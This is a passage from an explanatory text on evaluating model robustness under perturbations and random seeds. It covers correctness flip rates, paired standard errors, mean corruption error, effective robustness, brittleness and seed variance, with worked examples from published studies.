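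| State | Clean answer | Perturbed answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip (h) | Correct | Wrong | 100 |
| Correction (r) | Wrong | Correct | 40 |
| Persistent error (s) | Wrong | The same wrong answer | 45 |
| Changed error (w) | Wrong | A different wrong answer | 15 |
| Retained correctness (k) | Correct | Correct | 800 |

If each letter stands for the share of items in that state, the simplest scores are:

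- Clean accuracy: h + k = 90%
- Accuracy under perturbation: r + k = 84%
- Absolute drop: h − r = 6 percentage points
- Relative drop: (h − r) / (h + k) = 6.7%
- Correctness flip rate: h + r = 14%
- Label-change rate: h + r + w = 15.5%

Correctness changed on 140 items, but accuracy fell by only 6 points because 40 of the changes were corrections, which offset 40 of the 100 new errors. These proportions are realistic. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on synthetic corruptions and found that correctness changed on 13.9% of items on average.

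A reader cannot work out from the two accuracies alone how many items changed between correct and incorrect. The perturbation might have corrected anywhere from none to all of the 100 clean errors, so the number of harmful flips could be anywhere from 60 to 160. In total, correctness could have changed on 6% to 26% of items.

The term "flip rate" needs a definition wherever it appears. Some researchers count changes in correctness, while others count every change of answer, as Yang and colleagues did in their medical tests. For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich define the flip rate as how often a classifier's prediction changes between frames, divided by the same figure for AlexNet.

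### When the accuracy barely moves

Tran previews a language-model study in which swapping easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged, even though about fifty answers changed on each model. Reporting only average accuracy would have made the edit appear to have no effect.

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, found a similar pattern in models that look at a picture of a web page and decide where to click. They tested three related models on 390 steps taken from web tasks. Each model received one instruction that named the target and another that described its position, and answered both with and without written reasoning, giving 4,680 pairs of predictions for each change to the page. The table gives totals for all three models.

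| Change to the page | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Correctness flip rate | Drop (points) | Significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser zoom of 70% | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | 9 of 12 |
| New styles and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 0 of 12 |

The last column covers the 12 combinations of model, instruction type and reasoning mode. Zooming out and restyling the page changed correctness about equally often, but zooming out lowered accuracy four times as much. Clicks that succeed only on the new design offset new failures in the accuracy figure, but they don't help users whose clicks worked on the old design and now fail.

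A null run is even more important for a flip rate than for a drop in accuracy. If a model's answers vary by chance, some can change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. These changes tend to cancel in the drop, but they add up in the flip rate.

### The standard error of a paired drop

A different sample of 1,000 items would have given a slightly different drop. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. To calculate it for a paired test, give each item a value of −1 for a harmful flip, +1 for a correction and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is −0.06, and the average of their squares is 0.14. With n items, the standard error is

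√{[h + r − (h − r)²] / n} = √[(0.14 − 0.0036) / 1,000] = 0.0117

or about 1.2 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, which puts the drop between 3.7 and 8.3 points.

An evaluator who ignored the pairing would treat the two runs as separate samples:

√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 1,000] = 0.0150

The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points and a wider interval, from about 3.0 to 9.0. The estimated drop is 6 points with either formula, but using the unpaired one on paired data can make an evaluator miss a small, real drop. A test with separate sets of photographs would need about 1,650 in each set to match the precision of 1,000 pairs.

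Pairing helps because subtraction removes variation that both runs share. Wei and colleagues found that pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% under synthetic corruptions, but by less than 10% on their most damaging physical recaptures, where the classifiers got nearly everything wrong. Neither formula accounts for variation between training runs or between repeats of the test.

### What accuracy hides about confidence

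Many systems accept a model's answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and send the rest to a person. Wei and colleagues use two images of the same class to show what accuracy leaves out in such a system, with the threshold set at 0.8. The classifier labels both clean images correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After the perturbation, the classifier labels one correctly with confidence 0.6 and the other wrongly with confidence 0.8, so the system accepts only the wrong answer.

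These results fit two different histories:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| First history | Correct at 0.9, then correct at 0.6 | Correct at 0.6, then wrong at 0.8 |
| Second history | Correct at 0.9, then wrong at 0.8 | Correct at 0.6 both times |

In the first history, the system stops accepting a correct answer for image A and starts accepting a wrong one for image B. In the second, it accepts a correct answer for one image, then still accepts the answer for that image after it becomes wrong. In both histories, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, with one harmful flip and one answer that stays correct, and the system accepts one answer in each run. Only the record for each image shows whether the model's confident answers stayed correct under the perturbation.

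Wei and colleagues measured how much this matters in their larger synthetic test. They took the full results of both runs, removed the links between clean and perturbed images, and calculated what share of images could have stayed correct but lost acceptance. The range of possible values was 6.7 percentage points wide on average. When they added the number of images in each class that were correct in both runs, the range narrowed to 4.6 points. They proved that the other state counts cannot narrow the range further. The five states are therefore a better summary than accuracy alone, but an evaluator who wants others to study rejected answers has to publish the paired records.

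### Mean corruption error

A suite such as ImageNet-C produces dozens of error rates for each model. To combine them into the mean corruption error, Hendrycks and Dietterich take each corruption c, add up the model's error rates E at the five severities s and divide by AlexNet's total:

CE(c) = Σ E(model, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The score is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. AlexNet is the baseline by convention, and Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any other would do.

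The score is relative to AlexNet's errors, but it can be misread as the share of images a model misclassifies. ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7% but misclassifies only about 61% of the corrupted images. The average also obscures large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightness changes and 89% as many on frosted-glass blur.

Models can rank differently by mean corruption error than by error on clean images. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but its mean corruption error is lower, at 73.4%. The ranking by prediction stability can differ from both. Adding batch normalization to VGG-19 lowered its mean corruption error from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its predictions less stable on the slowly changing pictures of ImageNet-P.

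Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mean corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing by the same difference for AlexNet. This compares how much corruption increases each model's error. ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%, and they conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs.

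That conclusion depends on measuring the decline in percentage points. Corruption raises ResNet-50's error by about 37 points, from 23.9% to 61%. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, and the two published scores imply that corruption raises it by roughly 35 points, to about 79%. ResNet-50 is therefore slightly less robust by absolute drop, but it is clearly more robust by relative drop, because it loses about 48% of its clean accuracy while AlexNet loses about 63%.

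### Worst case over perturbations

An average can hide one perturbation that a model handles very badly, so some evaluators report the worst result, either across the whole test set or for each item. Suppose a model answers every clean item correctly, and each of three perturbations causes errors on a separate 10% of the items. Accuracy under the worst perturbation is 90%. If an item counts as correct only when the model gets it right under all three perturbations, accuracy is 70%.

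Adding perturbations to a test can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same set of perturbations.

### Effective robustness

Models that do well on clean items usually do well on perturbed ones too, so a high perturbed score may reflect general ability rather than robustness. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Model B is still more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points while A loses 5.

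To separate robustness from clean accuracy, they define effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is the model's clean accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy tend to reach. Suppose ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy score 68% under the shift, and those with 90% score 80%. Model A then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and model B of −4.

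Taori and colleagues estimate β from models trained without special robustness techniques. They convert each accuracy p to log[p / (1 − p)] and fit a straight line to the results. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the line's predictions, converted back to accuracies, always stay between 0% and 100%. An evaluator with only two or three models cannot fit a reliable line. The line also depends on which models the evaluator counts as ordinary, and on other shifts β may depend on the type of model.

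A technique that lowers clean accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little can raise effective robustness even though it makes the model worse on both. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the shifted accuracy with the technique minus the shifted accuracy without it. In their study of 204 ImageNet models, adversarially trained models gained 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames but had a relative robustness of −8.5 points.

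### Hard questions and unstable answers

A language model may miss a question because the question is hard, or because of how someone worded it. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate these two sources of variation. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests with typos and spacing changes, characters added at both ends, extra context such as a persona, and paraphrases. Then they split the variance of the model's correctness Y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

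Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

D is the question and P is the version of it. The first term measures how much the model's scores differ between questions, after averaging each question's score over all its versions. The second term measures how much the score varies between versions of the same question, averaged over the questions. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second term divided by the total.

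Two hypothetical models can both have 80% accuracy but differ in brittleness. The first gets the same 80% of the questions right in every version, so its brittleness is zero. The second gets every question right in eight versions out of ten, so all its variance comes from the wording and its brittleness is 100%.

The invented test with 1,000 items falls between these extremes. If the clean and perturbed runs are treated as two versions, average accuracy is 87% and the total variance is 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.113. Each of the 140 items whose correctness changed has a variance of 0.25, and the rest have a variance of zero, so the second term is 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035. Brittleness is therefore 0.035 / 0.113, or 31%, although accuracy fell by only 6 points.

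Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download), and for more than a quarter for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues point out that these shares are upper bounds. They ran each version only once, so an answer that would have changed even if the same wording were run again counts as sensitivity to wording.

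### Reading the headline figures

Romanou and colleagues report that perturbations lower average performance by up to about 21%. This is a drop in percentage points for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, under its worst perturbation in one group. Adding quotation marks at both ends of its prompts roughly halved its clean score, from 43.48% to 21.87%. Most drops were much smaller. Averaged over the four groups of perturbations, the worst-case loss was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

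These averages use the worst perturbation in each group. The six word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 3.2 points, but the worst of them, extra runs of spaces, lowered it by 6.5. The word-level test is also fairly severe, since the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo.

Some of the largest drops may be failures to follow the answer format. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.13% to 10.67%, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. Romanou and colleagues count an answer only if the model puts it inside a particular tag, so the model probably often failed to do that. A user would still get a poor reply, but the result is weaker evidence of whether the model understood the question.

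Their other main result is that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This counts any change in the order, so it is not the chance that two given models swap places. The rank correlation between the clean and perturbed orders measures how large the changes were. In a ranking of six, a single swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so it typically caused little more than one such swap. Without solved examples, padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67, a much larger change. Chance may also explain some swaps between models with similar scores.

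### Ceilings and floors

A model can lose only the accuracy it has. On a four-option test, a model that scores 30% is 5 points above guessing, while one that scores 95% is 70 points above. If the first falls to 27% and the second to 85%, the weaker model has the smaller drop, at 3 points against 10. An evaluator can adjust for this by dividing the drop by the distance between the clean score and the guessing rate g:

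(a₀ − a₁) / (a₀ − g)

where a₀ and a₁ are the clean and perturbed accuracies. The weaker model then loses 60% of its advantage over guessing, and the stronger one 14%. The adjustment becomes unreliable when the clean score is close to g, because a chance difference of one point then changes the result greatly.

A very weak model can get a high stability score, because a model that fails every version of a question is perfectly stable on it. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR's robustness score is highest when a model's best and worst scores on versions of the same question are close together. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models, 0.63, with an accuracy of 4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.59 with an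 accuracy of 47%.

The drop in accuracy reflects instability more fully when clean accuracy is near 100%. A model with 99% clean accuracy on 1,000 items makes only ten errors that a perturbation could correct, so corrections can offset at most ten harmful flips. At 50%, hundreds of flips in each direction could cancel out. But a very easy test can also hide damage, because a perturbation that might change many answers on harder items may only weaken the model's confidence on easy ones.

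Brittleness can be high when accuracy is either very high or very low. A nearly perfect model has little total variance, so a few scattered errors can make up most of it. A model that is guessing also changes its answers often. Romanou and colleagues found high brittleness on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that many models have reached similar competence on both, leaving wording as the main remaining difference. Unstable guessing is a more likely explanation for GPQA, where the nine open-weight models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested averaged 45%.

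### Is robustness separate from ability?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness mostly follows from mastering a task. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six tests, which ranged from judging film reviews to GPQA. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which varied the paraphrase, the number of solved examples, the kind of added noise and the temperature. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

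Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, which rose by 1.05 points for each point of accuracy. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and fully consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that stability will emerge as models improve and researchers may need to put less effort into measuring it.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a question that a model always gets right raises both accuracy and consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tried to allow for this by calculating how consistent a model would be if its successes on different versions were independent. For the film reviews, this gives 33% to 54%, far below the observed figures. But this baseline is easy to beat, because errors cluster on the harder reviews and leave the rest consistent.

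The six tests also differ greatly in difficulty, and much of the correlation probably comes from differences between tests. The correlation therefore supports the claim that models are more stable on easier tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models on the same task is also more stable.

Their own results include a clear exception on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The accuracies of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. A 22-point gap on 100 questions is too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

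Romanou and colleagues' results are another exception. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 8B had nearly the same clean accuracy on the six tests, 78.64% and 78.50%, but their average worst-case drops were 2.6 and 6.6 points. Most of the difference came from padding, where quotation marks lowered Qwen 8B's accuracy by 16.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9.

Greater ability on a task does not always make a model much more robust either. Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering questions that contained word-level noise. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but the accuracy lost to noise fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. They conclude that average performance alone is not enough to infer robustness.

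The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A model with high accuracy on a task will probably give fairly stable answers on that task, at least under mild changes of wording. But choosing between two models with similar clean scores still requires a perturbation test, because one may be much less stable than the other.

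## Random seeds and the uncertainty they create

A seed is the starting number that fixes the sequence of numbers a computer uses to make random choices. The training seed fixes choices such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training images, while the evaluation seed fixes choices made during testing, such as the noise pattern on each photograph. Changing either seed can change a robustness score even when the training recipe and the severity of the perturbation stay the same.

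A perturbation test has up to five sources of randomness. An evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for any of them, and each interval has a different meaning.

| Source | What differs between repeats | Question the interval answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Initial weights, order of the data, random edits to training images | How would another model from the same recipe score? |
| Perturbation draw | The noise pattern, or the shape of the fog | How would this model score with another draw at the same severity? |
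| Text sampling | The words a language model picks | How would this model score if it answered the same prompts again? |
| Starting scene | Where the robot and the objects are at the start | How would this policy do from other starting positions? |
| Test items | Which photographs or questions are in the test | How would this model score on other items of the same kind? |

Whether an uncertainty interval should include variation between training seeds depends on the claim. "This released robot policy loses 19 points under mild blur" needs no extra training seeds, because the policy's users will only run that one set of weights. But testing the claim "This training method makes classifiers more robust to blur" takes several training runs, because everyone who uses the method gets a different model.

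### How far identically trained models differ

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on clean images, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.11 percentage points, so clean accuracy gives little reason to prefer one over another.

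They then tested the models on ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. They did the same with 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the last stage of training, fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | BiT accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
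|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The spread in ResNet-50's accuracy across random seeds is about 22 times as large on pixelated images as on clean ones. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 models trained with different seeds would typically be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on clean ones.

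Clean accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy under each corruption, so it was little help in finding the better models. Every 95% interval for these correlations included zero. Accuracies under different corruptions were just as weakly correlated with each other, so a model that was more accurate on pixelated images was not noticeably more accurate on blurred ones. A sample of fifty models is too small to rule out a modest correlation.

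D'Amour and colleagues attribute the spread to underspecification, meaning that many different sets of weights solve the training task equally well. The clean photographs contain too little information to favour the weights that also handle pixelation, so whether training finds those weights depends on the seed. They contrast underspecification with failures in which the training data favour the wrong solution. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Every training run on such data would probably learn to use the ink.

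The table also shows that most of the damage is common to all the seeds. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, and a typical model differed from that average by only 2.4 points. One training run is therefore enough to show that pixelation badly harms ResNet-50, but a single model scoring 23% instead of 20% is not enough to show that a new training method is better.

A larger model and more data did not consistently reduce the spread. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 under pixelation but more than twice as much under reduced contrast. Some of BiT's variation may come from the three different methods D'Amour and colleagues used to set the initial weights for fine-tuning.

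### Real differences and test-set noise

Two equally good models make mistakes on different images, so one of them will usually come out ahead on any finite test. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured how much of the spread between seeds comes from this kind of luck. Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

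To test whether the highest-scoring models were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the second half. The run that scored highest on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Across training runs, a fully trained network's errors on different images are almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the trained networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both correctly. The actual figure was 21.83%.

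Jordan's formula separates real differences between models from this kind of luck. On a test with n items, the expected variance between training runs is

V_observed = (1 − 1/n) V_real + (1/n) V_item

V_real is the variance that the models' accuracy would have on an unlimited supply of similar images. V_item is the variance across runs in whether a model gets a single image right, averaged over images. An image that 60.7% of the runs get right contributes 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.239 to this average, and an image that every run gets right contributes nothing. With enough training runs, an evaluator can estimate V_observed and V_item and solve for V_real. For CIFAR-10, the real standard deviation was 0.033 points, so about 95% of the observed variance was test-set noise.

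Jordan then trained 1,000 ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet and applied the same method to five test sets.

| Test set | What it contains | Real standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The usual clean test images | 0.034 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings and other renditions | 0.181 |
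| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

On the three clearly shifted sets, models trained with different seeds differ in quality. Their true accuracy on sketches has a standard deviation of 0.257 points, so a group of 50 models should usually contain two that differ by more than a point. Jordan does not settle why this happens under shift. Underspecification is a plausible explanation, since the training photographs do little to determine how a network handles sketches.

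The two studies agree where they overlap. On ObjectNet, D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2 points for ResNet-50, and Jordan found 0.18 for ResNet-18. The much larger spread under pixelation is also almost entirely real. If errors are independent and the test has 50,000 images, test-set noise can produce a standard deviation of at most

√(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000) = 0.0018

or 0.18 points, compared with the observed 2.4. Under the brightness change, the same calculation gives 0.22 points against an observed 0.3, so noise could account for about half of that variance.

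Small test sets need more care. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The versions differed more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test, but there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. A statistical comparison that allowed for this difference in size still found a larger spread on the new camera (p = 0.007). Their evidence from a skin-disease model is weaker. They compared the spread within each of four skin types with the spread in random groups of the same size, and only one type stood out (p = 0.03), which could easily happen by chance in four comparisons.

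A seed that yields high accuracy under one shift does not necessarily do so under another. Among Jordan's 1,000 models, accuracy on sketches explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like pictures. For every other pair of test sets, the figure was below 1%.

### Where training seeds matter less

The results of some training methods hardly depend on the seed. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularized linear model on CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. Unlike a neural network, which has many good solutions, such a model has a single best one, and every run ends up close to it.

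Seed effects can also be large without any distribution shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Evaluators therefore have to measure the seed effect separately for each training recipe and test.

A seed effect also matters more when the drop in accuracy is small. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested models that make predictions from tables of data, such as school or medical records. One standard model lost 34.5 points of accuracy, with a standard error of 1.1 points, when it predicted students' answers at schools outside the training data. A standard model lost only 2.6 points, with a standard error of 1.6, when it predicted who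 votes in a region outside the training data. A seed effect of one point would barely change the first result but would be a large part of the second.

### Calculating the interval

Suppose an evaluator trains S models, tests each with R separate draws of the perturbation, and uses n separate items for each draw. The draws are nested within models, and the items within draws. The variance of the overall average is then

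Var(average) = σ²_train / S + σ²_draw / (SR) + σ²_item / (SRn)

Here σ²_train is the variance between trained models, σ²_draw is the variance between draws for one model, and σ²_item is the variance between items for one draw. Using more items reduces only the item term, while using more draws reduces both the draw and item terms. Only more training runs reduce the training term, so an evaluator with few trained models soon stops gaining precision by enlarging the test.

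As an invented example, five models from one recipe score 61%, 70%, 66%, 58% and 75% under shift, each on 10,000 items with one draw of the perturbation. Their average is 66%. Treating the trained models as the units, the evaluator calculates

- the standard deviation: √[(25 + 16 + 0 + 64 + 81) / 4] = 6.8 points
- the standard error: 6.8 / √5 = 3.05 points
- the 95% margin: 2.776 × 3.05 = 8.5 points

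The multiplier 2.776 comes from the t distribution. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval runs from 57.5% to 74.5%.

An evaluator who pooled all 50,000 predictions as if they were independent would calculate a margin of

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 50,000) = 0.0042

or 0.4 points. The resulting interval, from 65.6% to 66.4%, is about 20 times too narrow and contains only one of the five scores. The calculation treats 10,000 answers from one model as if they came from 10,000 separate training runs.

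Doubling the number of test items per model would leave the correct margin at about 8.5 points, because test-set noise contributes less than 1% of the variance between the scores. If the standard deviation stayed the same, ten training runs would reduce the margin to 4.9 points, and three would increase it to 16.9.

This margin applies to the recipe's average. Someone who plans to train a single model needs a wider interval, because that model will have its own luck:

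2.776 × 6.8 × √(1 + 1/5) = 20.7 points

The next model could therefore plausibly score between about 45% and 87%. Both calculations assume that the scores are roughly normal, and five scores are too few to check this.

To estimate the drop a perturbation causes, the evaluator calculates it for each of the five trained models and applies the same method to the five drops.

Most tests reuse the same items for every model, whereas the nested formula assumes that each model has its own. Reuse makes comparisons between models more precise, but any peculiarity of those items affects all the scores. The 8.5-point interval then applies only to new training runs on the same test. To account for new items too, the evaluator can resample both the models and the items many times and measure how much the average varies.

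Test cases can also be grouped in ways that make a simple count misleading. In CALVIN-MAX, the 1,526 test cases for each robot policy come from 385 chains of instructions, and all cases from the same chain share one unperturbed run. Pakdamansavoji therefore calculates the intervals by resampling whole chains.

### Sharing evaluation seeds between models

Two models should be compared on the same noise patterns, starting scenes and other random events. If one robot policy happens to start with the cup nearby and another with the cup in a far corner, part of the difference in their scores comes from the cup's position. Using the same evaluation seeds for both policies removes this source of difference, much as testing the same photographs clean and blurred gives a more precise estimate of the drop in accuracy.

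Two tests that use the same seed can still produce different random events. If two robots are tested with the same random sequence and one finishes its first episode early, they will use different parts of the sequence from the second episode on. Giving each episode or image its own seed prevents this. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues also give each perturbation in a combined test its own random sequence, so adding a second perturbation does not change the random draws for the first.

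A single shared seed tests every model on the same few starting scenes, and one model may suit them unusually well. Training more models cannot reveal this, because the new models are tested on the same scenes. A better test uses several evaluation seeds and tests every model on all of them.

Sharing training seeds between methods brings much less benefit. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed but multiplied one weight in one network of each pair by 1.001 at the start. After long training, the paired networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Two training methods differ by far more than one weight, so giving both the same seed does not make their results a matched pair. Jordan also found that changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect, so a seed number alone may not be enough for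 another laboratory to reproduce a model.

### Why reruns cannot replace new training runs

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example trained only the model that scored 75% and tested it 100 times with fresh noise. The scores would stay close to 75%, and their average would have a very narrow interval. That interval would be correct for that model but would not include the recipe's average of 66%. In the nested formula, the reruns reduce σ²_draw / (SR) but leave σ²_train / S unchanged, because S is still 1. If the classifier has no randomness of its own and the evaluator reuses the same stored images, the reruns add no information.

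Fine-tuning a pretrained model several times shows how much the final stage of training varies, but every version inherits the same pretraining. To separate the two stages, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version with 20 seeds. This gave 100 models per task, but only five independent pretraining runs. They found that the seed in either stage could change how much a model relied on stereotypes about gender and occupation. An interval based on 20 fine-tuning seeds of one pretrained model would have missed the variation from pretraining.

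### Choosing the best seed

A researcher who trains five models with different seeds and reports only the best will overstate what the method achieves. If scores average 66% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the best of five will average about 74%. A rival method with the same average, tested with a single seed, would typically look about 8 points worse.

It is reasonable to pick the best model for actual use, as long as the reported score comes from data that wasn't used to pick it. Doing so may not improve scores on ordinary clean tests. Jordan chose the best 15% of the smaller BERT models on a validation set (data set aside for such choices), and these models beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. The larger BERT models differed much more in real quality, so choosing among them could help.

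Under distribution shift, a high-scoring model may also be better than the others. In the invented example, test-set noise gives each score a standard error of only about half a point, so the 75% model's lead is far too large to be explained by which items were in the test set. The evaluator can select that model on one set of shifted items, test it once on another, and report the second score as the model's result, but the result for the method is still the average of all five models.

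The data used for selection must also resemble the intended conditions. Gardner and colleagues choose each model's settings by its accuracy on validation data without the shift and report accuracy on separate test data, so the shifted test data don't influence the choice. But in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on clean images barely predicted which seed would do best on corrupted ones, so the same rule would help little in picking a robust seed.

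### When only one checkpoint exists

Outside evaluators often have only one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and can't train another, but they can still test it thoroughly. Intervals computed across items, perturbation draws and starting scenes can support a claim such as "this model loses between 4 and 8 points under this blur", but not a claim that the training method caused the model's robustness or that the next version will behave similarly.

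A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the method can retrain a smaller version of the model several times. This gives a rough idea of how much results vary with the seed, but the spread may be different at full size, as it was for the two versions of BERT.

Another option is to test many released models and make a claim about the group. CALVIN-MAX does this with ten robot policies, each with one training seed in the main test. It found a 6.0-point gap between the timing effects of visual and physical changes. Resampling the chains gives a 95% interval of 4.1 to 7.9 for this gap, and treating the ten policies as the units gives about 3.8 to 8.2. The pattern therefore does not depend on one policy with a lucky seed. Pakdamansavoji does not rank the policies from these results, since a difference between two of them could come from their seeds.

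The developers of MoDE, one of the ten policies, released models trained with three different seeds, which allowed a direct check of the seed's effect. Pakdamansavoji ran all three on the same 486 cases from the subset used to form the hypotheses. The table shows how many percentage points better each did when a change arrived mid-motion than when it was there from the start.

| Training seed of MoDE | Changes to what the robot sees | Physical changes | Gap between the two (95% interval) |
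|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.4 | +0.9 | 8.6 (−0.6 to 18.0) |
| 2 | +6.8 | −0.9 | 7.7 (0.0 to 15.3) |
| 3 | +6.2 | −5.7 | 11.8 (3.1 to 20.5) |
| All three | +7.5 | −1.9 | 9.4 (4.4 to 14.5) |

The gap is positive for every seed, but only the third has an interval clearly above zero. Researchers who used only seed 1 would have called the result inconclusive, while those who used only seed 3 would have called it significant. The estimates are still compatible, because the intervals overlap almost completely. The true gaps may differ very little between seeds, but 486 cases are too few to tell.

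The intervals in the last row come from resampling the chains while keeping the same three seeds. Using the seeds as the units instead gives a similar interval for the gap, about [4.0, 14.7]. The interval for physical changes more than doubles in width, from [−5.8, +2.0] to about [−10.4, +6.6]. Both seed-based intervals are rough, because three seeds give little information about the spread across all possible seeds.

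### Language models and repeated sampling

Tests of large language models usually use released models, so repeating a test means sampling new answers, not retraining the model. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in their null run, while Romanou and colleagues sampled one answer to each version.

Repeated answers to one question are not independent questions. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with 80% accuracy, and half of the variance in correctness comes from differences between questions and half from sampling. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so each half is 0.08. With K answers to each question, the standard error of the accuracy is

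√[(0.08 + 0.08 / K) / 500]

The standard error is 1.8 points with one answer per question and 1.3 points with ten. Treating the ten answers as separate questions would give 0.6 points, which is far too small. Even with unlimited answers per question, the standard error would stay near 1.3 points, so an evaluator who wants more precision should add questions.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the sampling variation, but the results then apply only to that setting. If users will run the model at a higher temperature, the evaluator should sample several answers at that temperature for both clean and perturbed inputs.

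### Current practice and what to report

The number of training runs in recent robot studies varies with the cost of training.

| Study and task | Training runs per method | Tests of each trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, standard control tasks | 5 | 20 episodes per condition |
| Chen and colleagues, simulated humanoid and drawer | 3 | 128 episodes per condition |
| Chen and colleagues, battery insertion | 1 | Comparison with recorded demonstrations |
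| Pakdamansavoji, main test | 1 | 1,526 cases |
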